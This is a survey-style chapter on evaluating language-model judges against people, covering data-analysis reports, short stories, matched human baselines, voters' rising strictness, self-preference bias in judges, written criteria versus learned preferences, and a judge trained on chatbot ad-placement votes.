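Even within one source, the weights are averages. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates users' preferences from their choices between pairs of answers and finds that people differ in how much they like length, tables, emoji and hedging. How much they care about accuracy is harder to estimate, because a model in which some users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the choices about as well as one in which those users ignore accuracy.

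## Current judges compared with people: data reports and short stories

Developers also use language models to judge long pieces of work that have no answer key. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three current judges with people who had requested analyses of their own data.

Sun and colleagues built a website where a user uploads a dataset with a request, such as a model of house prices. Two language models analyse the data by writing and running code, and each writes a report, typically about 13 pages long. The user picks the better analysis without knowing which model produced it. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Sun and colleagues then gave 500 of the pairs of reports to the judges.

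| Judge | Agreement with users | Correlation with users' ranking of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

As with the Chatbot Arena votes, only one person judged each pair, so the highest achievable agreement is unknown.

The judges' rates of agreement with users were within a point of one another on single pairs but further apart on the ranking of models. If the judges' disagreements with users had been spread randomly across the models, the correlation between a judge's ranking and the users' ranking would have been very roughly 0.7, given the models' win rates. Claude's correlation was close to that. Luna's was low enough to suggest that it favoured some models more than the users did, though 12 models are too few to be sure.

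Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of pairs, and the judges did so in 56.7% on average, a gap of 13.0 points. Users also chose the report with more pages 11.3 points more often than the judges did. The gap for word count was only 2.9 points, so the extra pages that users liked probably held charts rather than prose. The judges chose the analysis with more tool calls (steps such as running code or opening a file) 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for users. In their written explanations, the judges stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

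The gaps for figures and pages may be smaller in general. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time, and the one with more pages 50.4%. Users in the sample of 500 liked both far more than users as a whole did, and a random sample would rarely differ by so much. Figures still seem to matter to users. In a regression on all the votes, adjusted for the competing models and eight other features, a report with one standard deviation more figures had 1.68 times the odds of winning, while more pages had no clear effect.

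### Charts against correctness

In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of them (40.5%). Luna and MiMo each chose it in 29 (78.4%), and Claude in 25 (67.6%).

The judges also determined which report counted as more correct, and no statistician checked their decisions, so the results don't establish that good charts fooled the users. When a judge picks the report it labeled more correct, that shows only that its choices are consistent. The sample is also small. The users' true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, so they may have had no preference either way.

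One disagreement between users and judges concerned a survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event such as death to occur. The user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6, which had stronger charts, but all three judges preferred the one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude and MiMo explained that Terra's report allowed for cases in which the event had not yet happened when the data ended, and that it did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Both principles are sound, and a user without statistical training could easily miss them, so the judges are probably right about the statistics in a case like this.

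The user's vote is still good evidence of which report that user found more useful. Users also considered accuracy, citing it in 48.5% of the votes that came with a reason, compared with 60.9% for completeness and 31.8% for better charts. An evaluator meant to predict users' choices should probably give charts more weight than these judges did, but votes alone are not enough to train an evaluator to catch bad statistics. Sun and colleagues suggest combining a reward model trained on the votes with separate checks of statistical rigour.

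### Short stories and a nearly unanimous judge

No such checks exist for fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models trained to reason before answering with stories by models without this training. The researchers made 60 pairs of stories, with a shared premise for each pair. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair and chose the better story on each of five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall.

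The judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities, and the story with the higher average won. It combined five set-ups, each handling the quality it had scored best in a trial on older stories. Four used Llama models from 2024 and one used the newer Qwen3.5-397B, so this mostly tests older judges.

| Pairing | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
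|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, default effort, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The contrast looks worse for the judge than it is because one column counts votes and the other counts pairs. If 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would pick that model 100% of the time.

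That defence does not work for the DeepSeek pairs, where readers slightly preferred V3's stories to R1's. The judge matched the majority of readers in only six of these 20 pairs, no better than tossing a coin. In one pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story, but the judge chose R1's. Across the whole study, the judge picked the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, so its verdicts gave almost no information about the individual stories beyond which model wrote them.

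Part of the near-unanimity comes from turning scores into choices, because a choice records only which story scored higher, not by how much. The reasoning models' stories scored only 0.41 points higher on average, and 0.21 points higher in the DeepSeek pairs, but a small lead in nearly every pair produces nearly 100% of the wins. In one pair, all seven readers found GPT-4o's story more empathetic than GPT-5's, but the judge scored GPT-5's story 5.0 for empathy and GPT-4o's 4.9, which counted as a win for GPT-5.

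The readers also weighted the qualities differently from one another. Engagement and authenticity best predicted the overall choice for two of them, while two others gave weight to most of the qualities. Individual readers preferred the reasoning model in 37% to 80% of pairs. The judge used a plain average for every story, so it could not have reproduced the readers' different priorities even if it had detected everything they noticed.

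None of this explains why the small lead nearly always went to the reasoning model. The researchers tested several possible causes:

- **Ties.** The judge's overall scores never tied, so the way of breaking ties could not have affected the 98.3%.
- **One faulty set-up.** All five set-ups preferred the reasoning model, in 87% to 99% of comparisons without a tie. Three of them used the same Llama model, however, so they are not five independent confirmations.
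- **Sentence length.** The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. This may explain some of the preference for GPT-5. It can't explain the preference for R1, whose sentences were about as long as V3's.
- **Familiarity.** A judge might favour text that it finds easy to predict. But in all 60 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B found the reasoning model's story harder to predict.
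- **Careless readers.** The median time per pair ranged from under two minutes for the fastest reader, an English major, to about seven for the slowest. Leaving out any one reader changed the results by at most 4.1 points.

Careful readers can disagree so much that the majority's choice means little. Any two readers chose the same story overall only 51.9% of the time. The researchers cite three pairs on which all seven readers agreed as a sign that clear differences produced consensus. This is weak evidence, because seven people tossing coins would all agree on about one pair in 60.

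The age of the judge's examples remains a plausible cause. Its scores had correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of 97 older stories, some by people and some by much weaker models. A judge that can tell a poor story from a good one may detect little difference between two competent ones, and its scores may then depend on some feature of style that the researchers did not measure. They also tested only a judge that scores stories one at a time. A judge that compares two stories directly might behave differently.

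### A fairer comparison with people

Studies often find that judges match or surpass people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these findings come from comparing the judge and the people in different ways.

Researchers usually take the median of the human ratings for each item and measure how well the judge agrees with it. They measure human agreement by comparing individual raters with one another. Suppose three raters give a text 3, 4 and 5. A judge that gives 4 matches the median, while the raters differ from one another by one or two points. Taking the median removes the raters' individual quirks from the score the judge is compared with, but those quirks still affect the comparisons between raters.

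He and colleagues' matched baseline gives people the same advantage. They take each rater in turn, pool the ratings of all the others, and measure how well the one agrees with the rest. They applied it to published ratings from three software benchmarks:

- 1,163 summaries of pieces of code, with three ratings each
- 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes on a change to the code, with six raters
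- 124 pieces of code rated for readability by nine students

In each case they used the judge that had done best in the original study. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| What people rated | Judge | Judge with pooled label | People with one another | One person with the pooled others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of code summaries, Java | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
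| Content of code summaries, Python | GPT-4-turbo | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the judge beats people on the usual comparison but falls behind them on the matched one. Neither shortfall is statistically significant, so the matched comparison removes the evidence that the judge is better at these two tasks but does not show that it is worse. People are clearly ahead in the other three rows.

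A matched baseline does not always make the comparison fair. On the code summaries that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while people scored about zero even on the matched baseline. He and colleagues suspected that the model led because of how the items were selected, which may also explain the lead of the model that Elangovan and colleagues tested on disputed items. Choosing items because raters disagreed on them guarantees low agreement among those raters, but it puts no such limit on a judge whose ratings were not used in the selection.

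To test this, they used one of the three human ratings in place of the judge's and compared it with the other two, on summaries where those two differed. This "human judge" led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

Newer models did not do consistently better. He et al. ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the original studies' prompts. The models scored between 0.17 and 0.19 on readability, below Mistral Large's 0.28, and between 0.60 and 0.64 on why a change was made, below GPT-4's 0.75. Prompts written for the newer models might have raised their scores. CodeVisionary, in which several copies of a model discuss a score before settling on it, reached 0.52 on readability. This was above the matched baseline of 0.40, but the difference was not significant, and CodeVisionary did poorly on several other criteria.

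A matched baseline requires at least three ratings per item, and He and colleagues recommend four or more. The DSArena votes can't provide this baseline because each user judged an analysis of their own data.

### Voters who became harder to please

People's standards can also change after a judge has learned them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this on Chatbot Arena, where voters can choose either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad.

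A growing share of "both are bad" votes could mean that the models got worse. To rule this out, the researchers used only models that do not change: dated versions such as gpt-4-0314, which the developer promises not to update, and open models with published weights. They then compared votes on the same pair of models at different times. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that received at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

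Unchanged models can still get harder questions or run with different settings, but the share also rose each month by 1.30 points on easy English prompts and by 2.12 points for pairs of open models. It kept rising between changes to the website's design. New, fussier visitors can't fully explain the rise either, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month. They identified voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people.

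Which model people preferred hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about two-thirds of the votes that named a winner, with no upward or downward trend. The researchers explain the difference with a simple model. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The vote is "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

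Suppose a voter thinks answer A is worth 6 and answer B is worth 4. If the voter's minimum is 5, they pick A. If the minimum rises to 7, they reject both, although A still seems better. The votes can't show whether people raised their minimum or looked more closely and found more faults.

How a higher minimum affects an evaluator trained on old votes depends on what the evaluator learned. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from which answer won, so a higher minimum does not by itself make its training data out of date. An evaluator that learned which answers are acceptable will be too lenient. If trained on the 2023 votes for those fourteen pairs, it would predict that people reject both answers about 15% of the time, but by 2024 they did so 23% of the time. Training sets that keep only answers above a certain rating have the same weakness, because a top rating may not mean the same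 thing from one year to the next.

Chen and colleagues found that a fixed set of reference models can correct for changes in strictness. For each of 18 models with many votes, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. Developers could do something similar by periodically asking people to rate the same old answers again.

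However, even if people's preference between two old models stays steady, their old votes may not predict how they will choose between new kinds of answer. The stronger model's share also fell by up to nine points in the first months of the data, when there were few votes. The records end in August 2024, so they don't show whether people have kept getting stricter.

### Judges and their own answers

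GPT-5.6 Luna was both a judge in the DSArena comparison and one of the 12 models that wrote the reports. Such overlaps are common, and they matter if judges favour their own work.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so the researchers compared the rank it gave its answer with the ranks that the other judges gave the same answer:

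self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. Its win rates imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's gap was only 0.97, but this understates its preference for its own answers. The other judges already ranked them at about 2.0, so the gap would have been only about 1.0 even if it had put itself first every time.

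The models showed self-preference in the main experiment even though the names were hidden, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard. Showing the names reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the list of criteria from the prompt made almost no difference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that much of what looks like self-preference is confusion. A model that gets a question wrong often can't recognise the right answer either, and may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. They measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong or inferior answer to a better one, and how often it still chose the worse answer when its own was replaced with another model's wrong or inferior answer. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

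On average, this removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had found. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose its own wrong answers to maths problems 33% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often. About half the cases remained statistically significant, and larger models often showed the clearest bias. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Most of the 16 models date from 2024 or earlier.

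Confusion is a poor explanation for the strongest results in the medical study. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. That could make the two Qwen models look biased towards their own answers, because the other judges ranked those answers near the bottom. But random ranking could not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers at 1.7 when the other judges placed them at 4.7.

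A more likely explanation is that a model writes the kind of answer it rates highly. It could then favour its own answers without recognising them, though recognition may add to the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. The bias persisted when the texts compared were equally easy for the judge to predict, so familiar wording is not the whole cause.

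Evidence on whether judges favour related models is weaker and more mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own families, but this changed the models' ranking little. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points more than the other judges did, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family.

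Most of these studies compare judges with other judges, so they can't show whether people would side with the judge or with its critics. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished collecting doctors' opinions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, does use human labels. It measured how much more often a judge preferred a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most combinations of judge and model.

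## Written criteria or learned examples: judging creative work

The judge in the short-story study scored five qualities that the researchers chose in advance. Readers may also like a story for reasons not on that list. Spangher and colleagues, whose comparison of base and tuned judges came up earlier, mainly wanted to know how much of people's taste written criteria can capture, and how much a model can learn only from examples of what people chose.

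### Choices people had already made

Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements. Instead of hiring people to compare answers, the researchers collected records of decisions that people had made for their own reasons in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The decisions come from gatekeepers, such as a conference that accepts a paper or a moderator who removes a post, from experts who pick a few winners, such as prize juries, and from crowds who vote, cite or follow. All but 16 million of the judgements are totals of votes and other engagement, with no record of who made each one.

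The researchers used these records to build 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a joke will do well with voters. Their main comparisons use 28 of them.

### Three ways to predict a choice

The simplest predictor uses only programs that check a text. Of 940 program-based measures, 17 run a real test, all on software, and 918 are only statistics of the text, such as its length. One program meant to assess plot gives a story credit for being long enough, having several paragraphs, and maintaining its share of words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" after the first third.

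The next predictor adds written criteria. Gemma 4 31B rates each text on one criterion at a time, such as whether the prose would flow when read aloud, as 1, 0.5, 0 or "no evidence". Another model then learns from people's choices how much to weight each score, much as in Cao and colleagues' reweighting.

The third predictor, which the researchers call the full model, is Llama 3.1 8B trained directly on texts and outcomes. In some versions, the text also includes the criterion scores. The model can use any pattern that correlates with success, even one that no one can name.

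The researchers compare the predictors by AUC, which here is the chance that a success outscores a failure. The articulability gap is what the full model predicts beyond the programs and criteria:

gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(programs and criteria)

Some tasks are much more predictable than others, so the researchers also calculate a share, after subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would give:

articulable share = (AUC(programs and criteria) − 0.5) / (AUC(full model) − 0.5)

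If the share were 100%, the criteria would capture everything the full model can predict, but not necessarily everything people like. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* argues that professionals' disagreements about creative work reflect real differences in taste. These predictors, like an ordinary reward model, cannot represent such differences.

### Votes on short stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote on them. The researchers took 96,080 stories, half of them with a score of at least 10. Popular stories had been about 30% longer on average, so the researchers evened out the lengths. They also kept all the stories for a prompt together, so the full model could not train on one reply to a prompt and be tested on another. These are the results for 7,008 stories the model was not trained on.

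| Predictor | AUC | Share of what the full model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 37% |
| Programs and the original criteria | 0.650 | 51% |
| The same, after seven rounds of searching for more criteria | 0.665 | 57% |
| Full model | 0.792 | 100% |

The criteria rank a popular story above an unpopular one about two times in three, while the full model does so nearly four times in five, a gap of 0.127.

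### From code to fiction

Spangher and colleagues report that people's predictable preferences are at least 85% articulable in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% articulable in humour, creative writing and peer review. They also call humour highly articulable, which seems to contradict this grouping, but calculating the articulable share for each of the 28 tasks from their results resolves the contradiction.

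| Field | Median task | Lowest task |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 92% | 72% (accepted code changes) |
| Mathematics | 91% | 74% (votes on answers) |
| Journalism | 88% | 68% (engagement with tweets) |
| Law | 86% | 85% (comments that changed a rule) |
| Humour | 85% | 68% (posts removed by moderators) |
| Creative writing | 66% | 27% (posts removed by moderators) |
| Peer review | 61% | 58% (citations) |

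Humour is at the top of the lower range, almost level with law, but a program can check much less of it. In the median humour task, programs capture only 30% of the predictable preference. A language model can recognise misdirection in a joke, but it is hard to write a program that does.

The 27% in creative writing is misleading. It comes from moderators' decisions in four Reddit communities. The researchers first fitted a single set of weights to all four, which gave an AUC of 0.606. When they fitted each community separately, the AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of that gap was therefore due to disagreement between communities about which criteria matter. Separate weights did not help in eight other tasks, where the researchers divided the texts by genre, government agency or subject.

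The peer-review figure has a different limitation, because the predictors read only titles and abstracts while reviewers had the whole paper. It therefore measures only how well criteria capture what can be learned about a paper's prospects from its abstract.

Crowd votes generally had larger gaps than experts' selections. Spangher and colleagues suggest that this is because large groups develop unwritten norms. The gap tended to grow with the number of people behind each decision (correlation 0.46), but the number of people depends largely on the type of decision, so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

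### Criteria the search missed

The gap would mean little if the researchers had simply failed to think of good criteria. To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology. If half the species in an ecologist's latest catch are new, many more probably remain uncaught. If nearly all are familiar, few do. Here the species are criteria. In each round, language models looked at texts that the current criteria had misjudged and proposed new ones. If μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new, and G is the AUC gained from the search so far, then

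value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the missing criteria should add at most 0.009 to the AUC. That would bring it to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. To test it, the researchers cut their searches short and checked whether later gains stayed within the limit. They state at one point that the limit held in all 30 tests, but their detailed results show that it held in 18. It held more often, in 13 of 16 tests, once a search had run for at least three rounds.

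The researchers found a bigger problem when they added criteria from three other published methods. The AUC for stories rose from 0.665 to 0.703, a gain four times the supposed maximum, and gains exceeded the maximum on ten of 13 tasks. Including these criteria and the estimated missing value lowers the average share that written criteria fail to capture on those tasks from 38% to 21%. The full model still performs clearly better on stories, but the original shares understate what written criteria can do.

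### Fame, timing and other cues

Votes and prizes also depend on fame, timing and luck. If a text gives away any of these, the full model can use the clue, and the result will look like taste that hasn't been written down. The researchers made a similar mistake with a yearly list of the best very short stories. They took the winners from live websites and the other stories from an archive, and the source alone predicted the winners with an AUC of 0.90. When they took all the stories from the archive, the AUC of a simple word-counting model fell from 0.799 to 0.541.

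The researchers looked for subtler cues in three ways. They scrambled the words of each text to see which criteria actually measured length or vocabulary. They compared texts of similar date, topic or length to see whether a cue still predicted success. They also used a language model to classify each cue as concerning either the quality of the work or its circumstances. This classification is partly a matter of opinion, since readers may like a text for its length, for example. The researchers then deleted the cues from the texts, compared only texts that shared them, or subtracted the part of the predictor's score that the cues could explain.

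Subtracting 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC on stories from 0.792 to 0.737, which is still higher than the criteria's AUC. But the model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks that the researchers checked this way. They consider the other ten inconclusive, because subtracting a cue also removes any real quality that correlates with it. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether taste explains the gap between the model and the criteria in those ten tasks.

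Timing was the most serious problem for the stories. A story's posting time and place in the thread predicted votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did by reading the story. Allowing for timing along with the other cues reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing stories posted at similar points in a thread instead left a gap of between 0.057 and 0.089. Timing therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. It made almost no difference for jokes.

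The story dataset does not identify authors, so the researchers could not check whether the full model had learned to recognise popular writers. They could check this on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, where the full model's advantage was smaller for authors in its training data. If the model relied on recognising authors, one would expect its advantage to be larger for them.

### Stronger judges and better rubrics

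A weak judge could also make good criteria look bad. The researchers had five models apply the same criteria to the stories, and the AUC ranged from 0.619 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.660 with Gemma 4 31B. Rewriting the instructions for each judge helped most on paper acceptance, where it raised Gemma's AUC from 0.642 to 0.694, still below the full model's 0.777. On two question-and-answer tasks, combining the scores of seven judges added at most 0.005.

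A slightly better judge is therefore unlikely to close the larger gaps, though a much better one might. All the judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the stronger ones did better on the stories. No specialist wrote a rubric for the study, so it remains untested how well a leading commercial model would judge using an experienced editor's criteria.

The researchers also asked Gemma, without giving it any criteria, whether a text would succeed. For citations, adding its answer to the criteria gave an AUC of 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884, though Gemma may have memorized which papers became well known. On stories, its answers alone did worse than the criteria, with an AUC of 0.607.

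To help show what the criteria miss, the researchers also trained Llama on 60-word descriptions of the stories instead of the stories themselves. Gemma wrote the descriptions without seeing the votes. With about 77,000 examples, this reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for training on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore kept 77% of the full model's advantage over the criteria. Most of what the criteria miss can be put into words about a particular story, but it is harder to write down a general rule for which stories people will like, which Llama learned from the votes.

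### Training from rubrics or from choices

Developers often use rubrics to reward a model during training. Spangher and colleagues argue that giving written criteria more weight loses more of the unwritten preference, while favouring the full model's judgement sacrifices much less of what the criteria measure. For each prompt, they had three language models write 18 texts under varied instructions, added human-written ones, and ranked them all using the criteria and the full model separately. The full model's top-ranked text averaged about the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking, but the criteria's top-ranked text averaged only about the 60th in the full model's ranking. A random choice would average the 50th. Among the generated stories, the criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

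Nobody rated these texts, and the researchers did not train a model on either reward. The experiment therefore shows that the two predictions favor different things, but not that people would agree with the full model.

Real choices provide better evidence. The researchers took groups of texts in which people had preferred some to others, and checked how often each predictor ranked a preferred text first. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks, by 6 percentage points for stories and 17 for citations. When the researchers removed some of the criteria, the full model's lead tended to grow as the articulability gap widened.

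When a rubric is the only source of reward, training does nothing to preserve qualities that the rubric leaves out, and may weaken them to strengthen the ones it includes. If the rubric rewards dialogue and payoff but not ambiguity, training could produce busy stories that explain too much. A reward model trained on votes could reward ambiguity if voters like it, but it could also learn to reward whatever is in fashion.

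Learning from choices also takes a lot of data. Llama reached an AUC of about 0.71 when trained on 6,000 stories, compared with 0.79 on 24,000 and 0.80 on 77,000. A developer with only a few hundred choices would probably do better to fit weights to named qualities, as Cao and colleagues did for chat answers.

Developers can combine written criteria and learned examples by giving the full model the criterion scores along with the text. In most of the researchers' tests, adding the scores made little difference, presumably because the model had already learned from the text what the criteria measure.

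Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap first and relying on rubrics where it is small. But even a small gap can lead to worse choices when the candidates are close in quality. On a mathematics question site, the gap was smaller for predicting which answer the asker accepted than for predicting votes. Choosing by the criteria instead of the full model lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points for accepted answers, but by only about 1 point for votes.

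## Training a judge on people's votes: advertising in chatbot answers

A company that puts advertisements in its chatbot's answers has to decide where they go. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people compare versions of an answer that differed mainly in the position of the advertisement. They then tested whether chat models could predict people's choices, and whether a small model could learn to predict them better.

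The study matched each of 258 real chatbot conversations with an advertisement for a related product. The advertisement went before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, and a language model adjusted the advertisement's wording to fit. Students and researchers at universities in the US, Canada and China compared all six pairs of these four versions, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark. They answered A, B or tie when asked which version read more naturally, which made the advertisement easier to notice, which kept the rest of the answer more useful, which made them more likely to click, which seemed more trustworthy and which they preferred overall. This gave 18,576 judgements.

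People liked advertisements least at the front. They preferred unmarked ones late in the answer and marked ones after it.

### Eight untrained judges and one trained one

Ai and colleagues put the same questions to eight chat models without training them for the task. They also trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on about four-fifths of the judgements. Each preference pair consisted of two verdicts. If a person chose A, "A" was the preferred answer, and "B" and "tie" were both rejected. In the experiments described earlier, DPO rarely changed which of two long answers was more probable, but one-word verdicts probably start much closer together in probability, so their order is easier to change. The table shows how often each judge matched people on the remaining fifth.

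| Judge | Marked advertisements | Unmarked advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 50.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2% | 49.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.0% | 46.2% |
| Majority vote of these eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
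| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The test set seems to include every comparison in both orders, so always answering A would score about 40%. Before training, Qwen3-8B did no better than that. After training, it beat all eight larger models and their majority vote. The benchmark keeps only one person's answer to each question, so nobody knows how close 55.8% is to the best possible score.

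The trained judge's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from ties. People called a tie on 20% of the test items with marked advertisements and 17% of those with unmarked ones. GPT-5.4 identified fewer than 4% of these ties, although it was instructed to call a tie when unsure. The trained judge identified 21% of the ties for marked advertisements and 53% for unmarked ones. When people did choose a version, GPT-5.4 agreed with them slightly more often than the trained judge did, by 59% to 58% for marked advertisements and 60% to 56% for unmarked ones. A judge that calls more ties will miss more of these clear choices, so the figures don't show that GPT-5.4 judges placement better. Training also improved Qwen3-8B on clear choices, which account for about 70% of its improvement. Before training, it matched most of people's choices of B but only 20% of their choices of A for marked advertisements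 and 12% for unmarked ones. After training, it matched about half of their choices of A in both cases.

The lead may also be smaller on new conversations. Ai and colleagues write that they kept all comparisons from one conversation on the same side of the split between training and test data. That would give the six questions equal numbers of test items, but for marked advertisements the reported accuracies fit numbers that range from 550 to 656 across the questions. Elsewhere the paper describes a split "at the original question level". If they split the data that way, the judge had often trained on the same person's answers to other questions about the same pair.

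### Why the majority vote did not help

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each pick the right one of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 84% of the time. If all five are instead wrong on the same 30% of pairs, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and adding more judges who make the same mistakes won't improve that.

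On average, two of the eight judges gave the same verdict on about 64% of items, but each judge matched people on only about half. For marked advertisements, all eight judges gave their highest overall score to the position after the answer, as people did. For unmarked ones, people preferred the advertisement late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges still scored the position after it highest, so a vote among them will repeat that preference. On a scale where the four positions add up to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the position after the answer 0.69 for unmarked advertisements, compared with people's 0.28.

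Some of the shared "mistakes" may come from the labels. If one person made an unusual choice, eight sensible judges could all disagree with it, and a vote among them would not recover it. People's average preferences were far more stable than their individual choices. When Ai and colleagues split the conversations into random halves, the overall scores for the four positions correlated at about 0.97 between the halves. These scores imply that a rule that always picked the more popular position, without reading either version, would match about 60% of people's clear overall choices for marked advertisements and 62% for unmarked ones, so much of what training can teach here is quite simple.

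### Training on verdicts, with and without reasoning

The simplest way to train a judge is instruction tuning on prompts that contain two answers, with the correct verdict as the reply. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, labelled by language models. Before this training, the model was right on 52% of held-out pairs when asked to name the better answer immediately. Afterwards it was right on about 73%, the same as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

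They also trained a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. They had no written reasoning to train it on, so they had the model write several judgements of each pair and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the label. They then used DPO to make the judgements with correct verdicts more probable relative to the others. Training the model to imitate only the correct judgements barely improved on the untrained model.

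The reasoning judge scored 73.9% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, no better than the judge trained on verdicts alone. It scored higher than that judge on RewardBench, which neither had trained on (81.9% against 78.9%). The difference was much larger when Mahan and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on mathematics, code and logic problems and tested them on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

| Judge | Reasoning questions in RewardBench |
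|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning before its verdict | 76.6% |
| Trained on bare verdicts | 70.8% |
| Trained to reason before its verdict | 87.2% |

The ordinary reward model scored about 94% on data like its training set but worse than chance on these questions. The reasoning judge was slightly less accurate on the familiar data, at 90.2%, and took much more compute to run because each verdict was a majority vote over 32 attempts.

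### Rewarding a correct verdict

Developers now often train reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the final verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of one pair and six reach the correct verdict, so the average reward is 0.75. Dr. GRPO, a common version of the method, subtracts this average from each reward, giving each correct judgement a credit of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and each wrong one a credit of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct judgements and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the credit.

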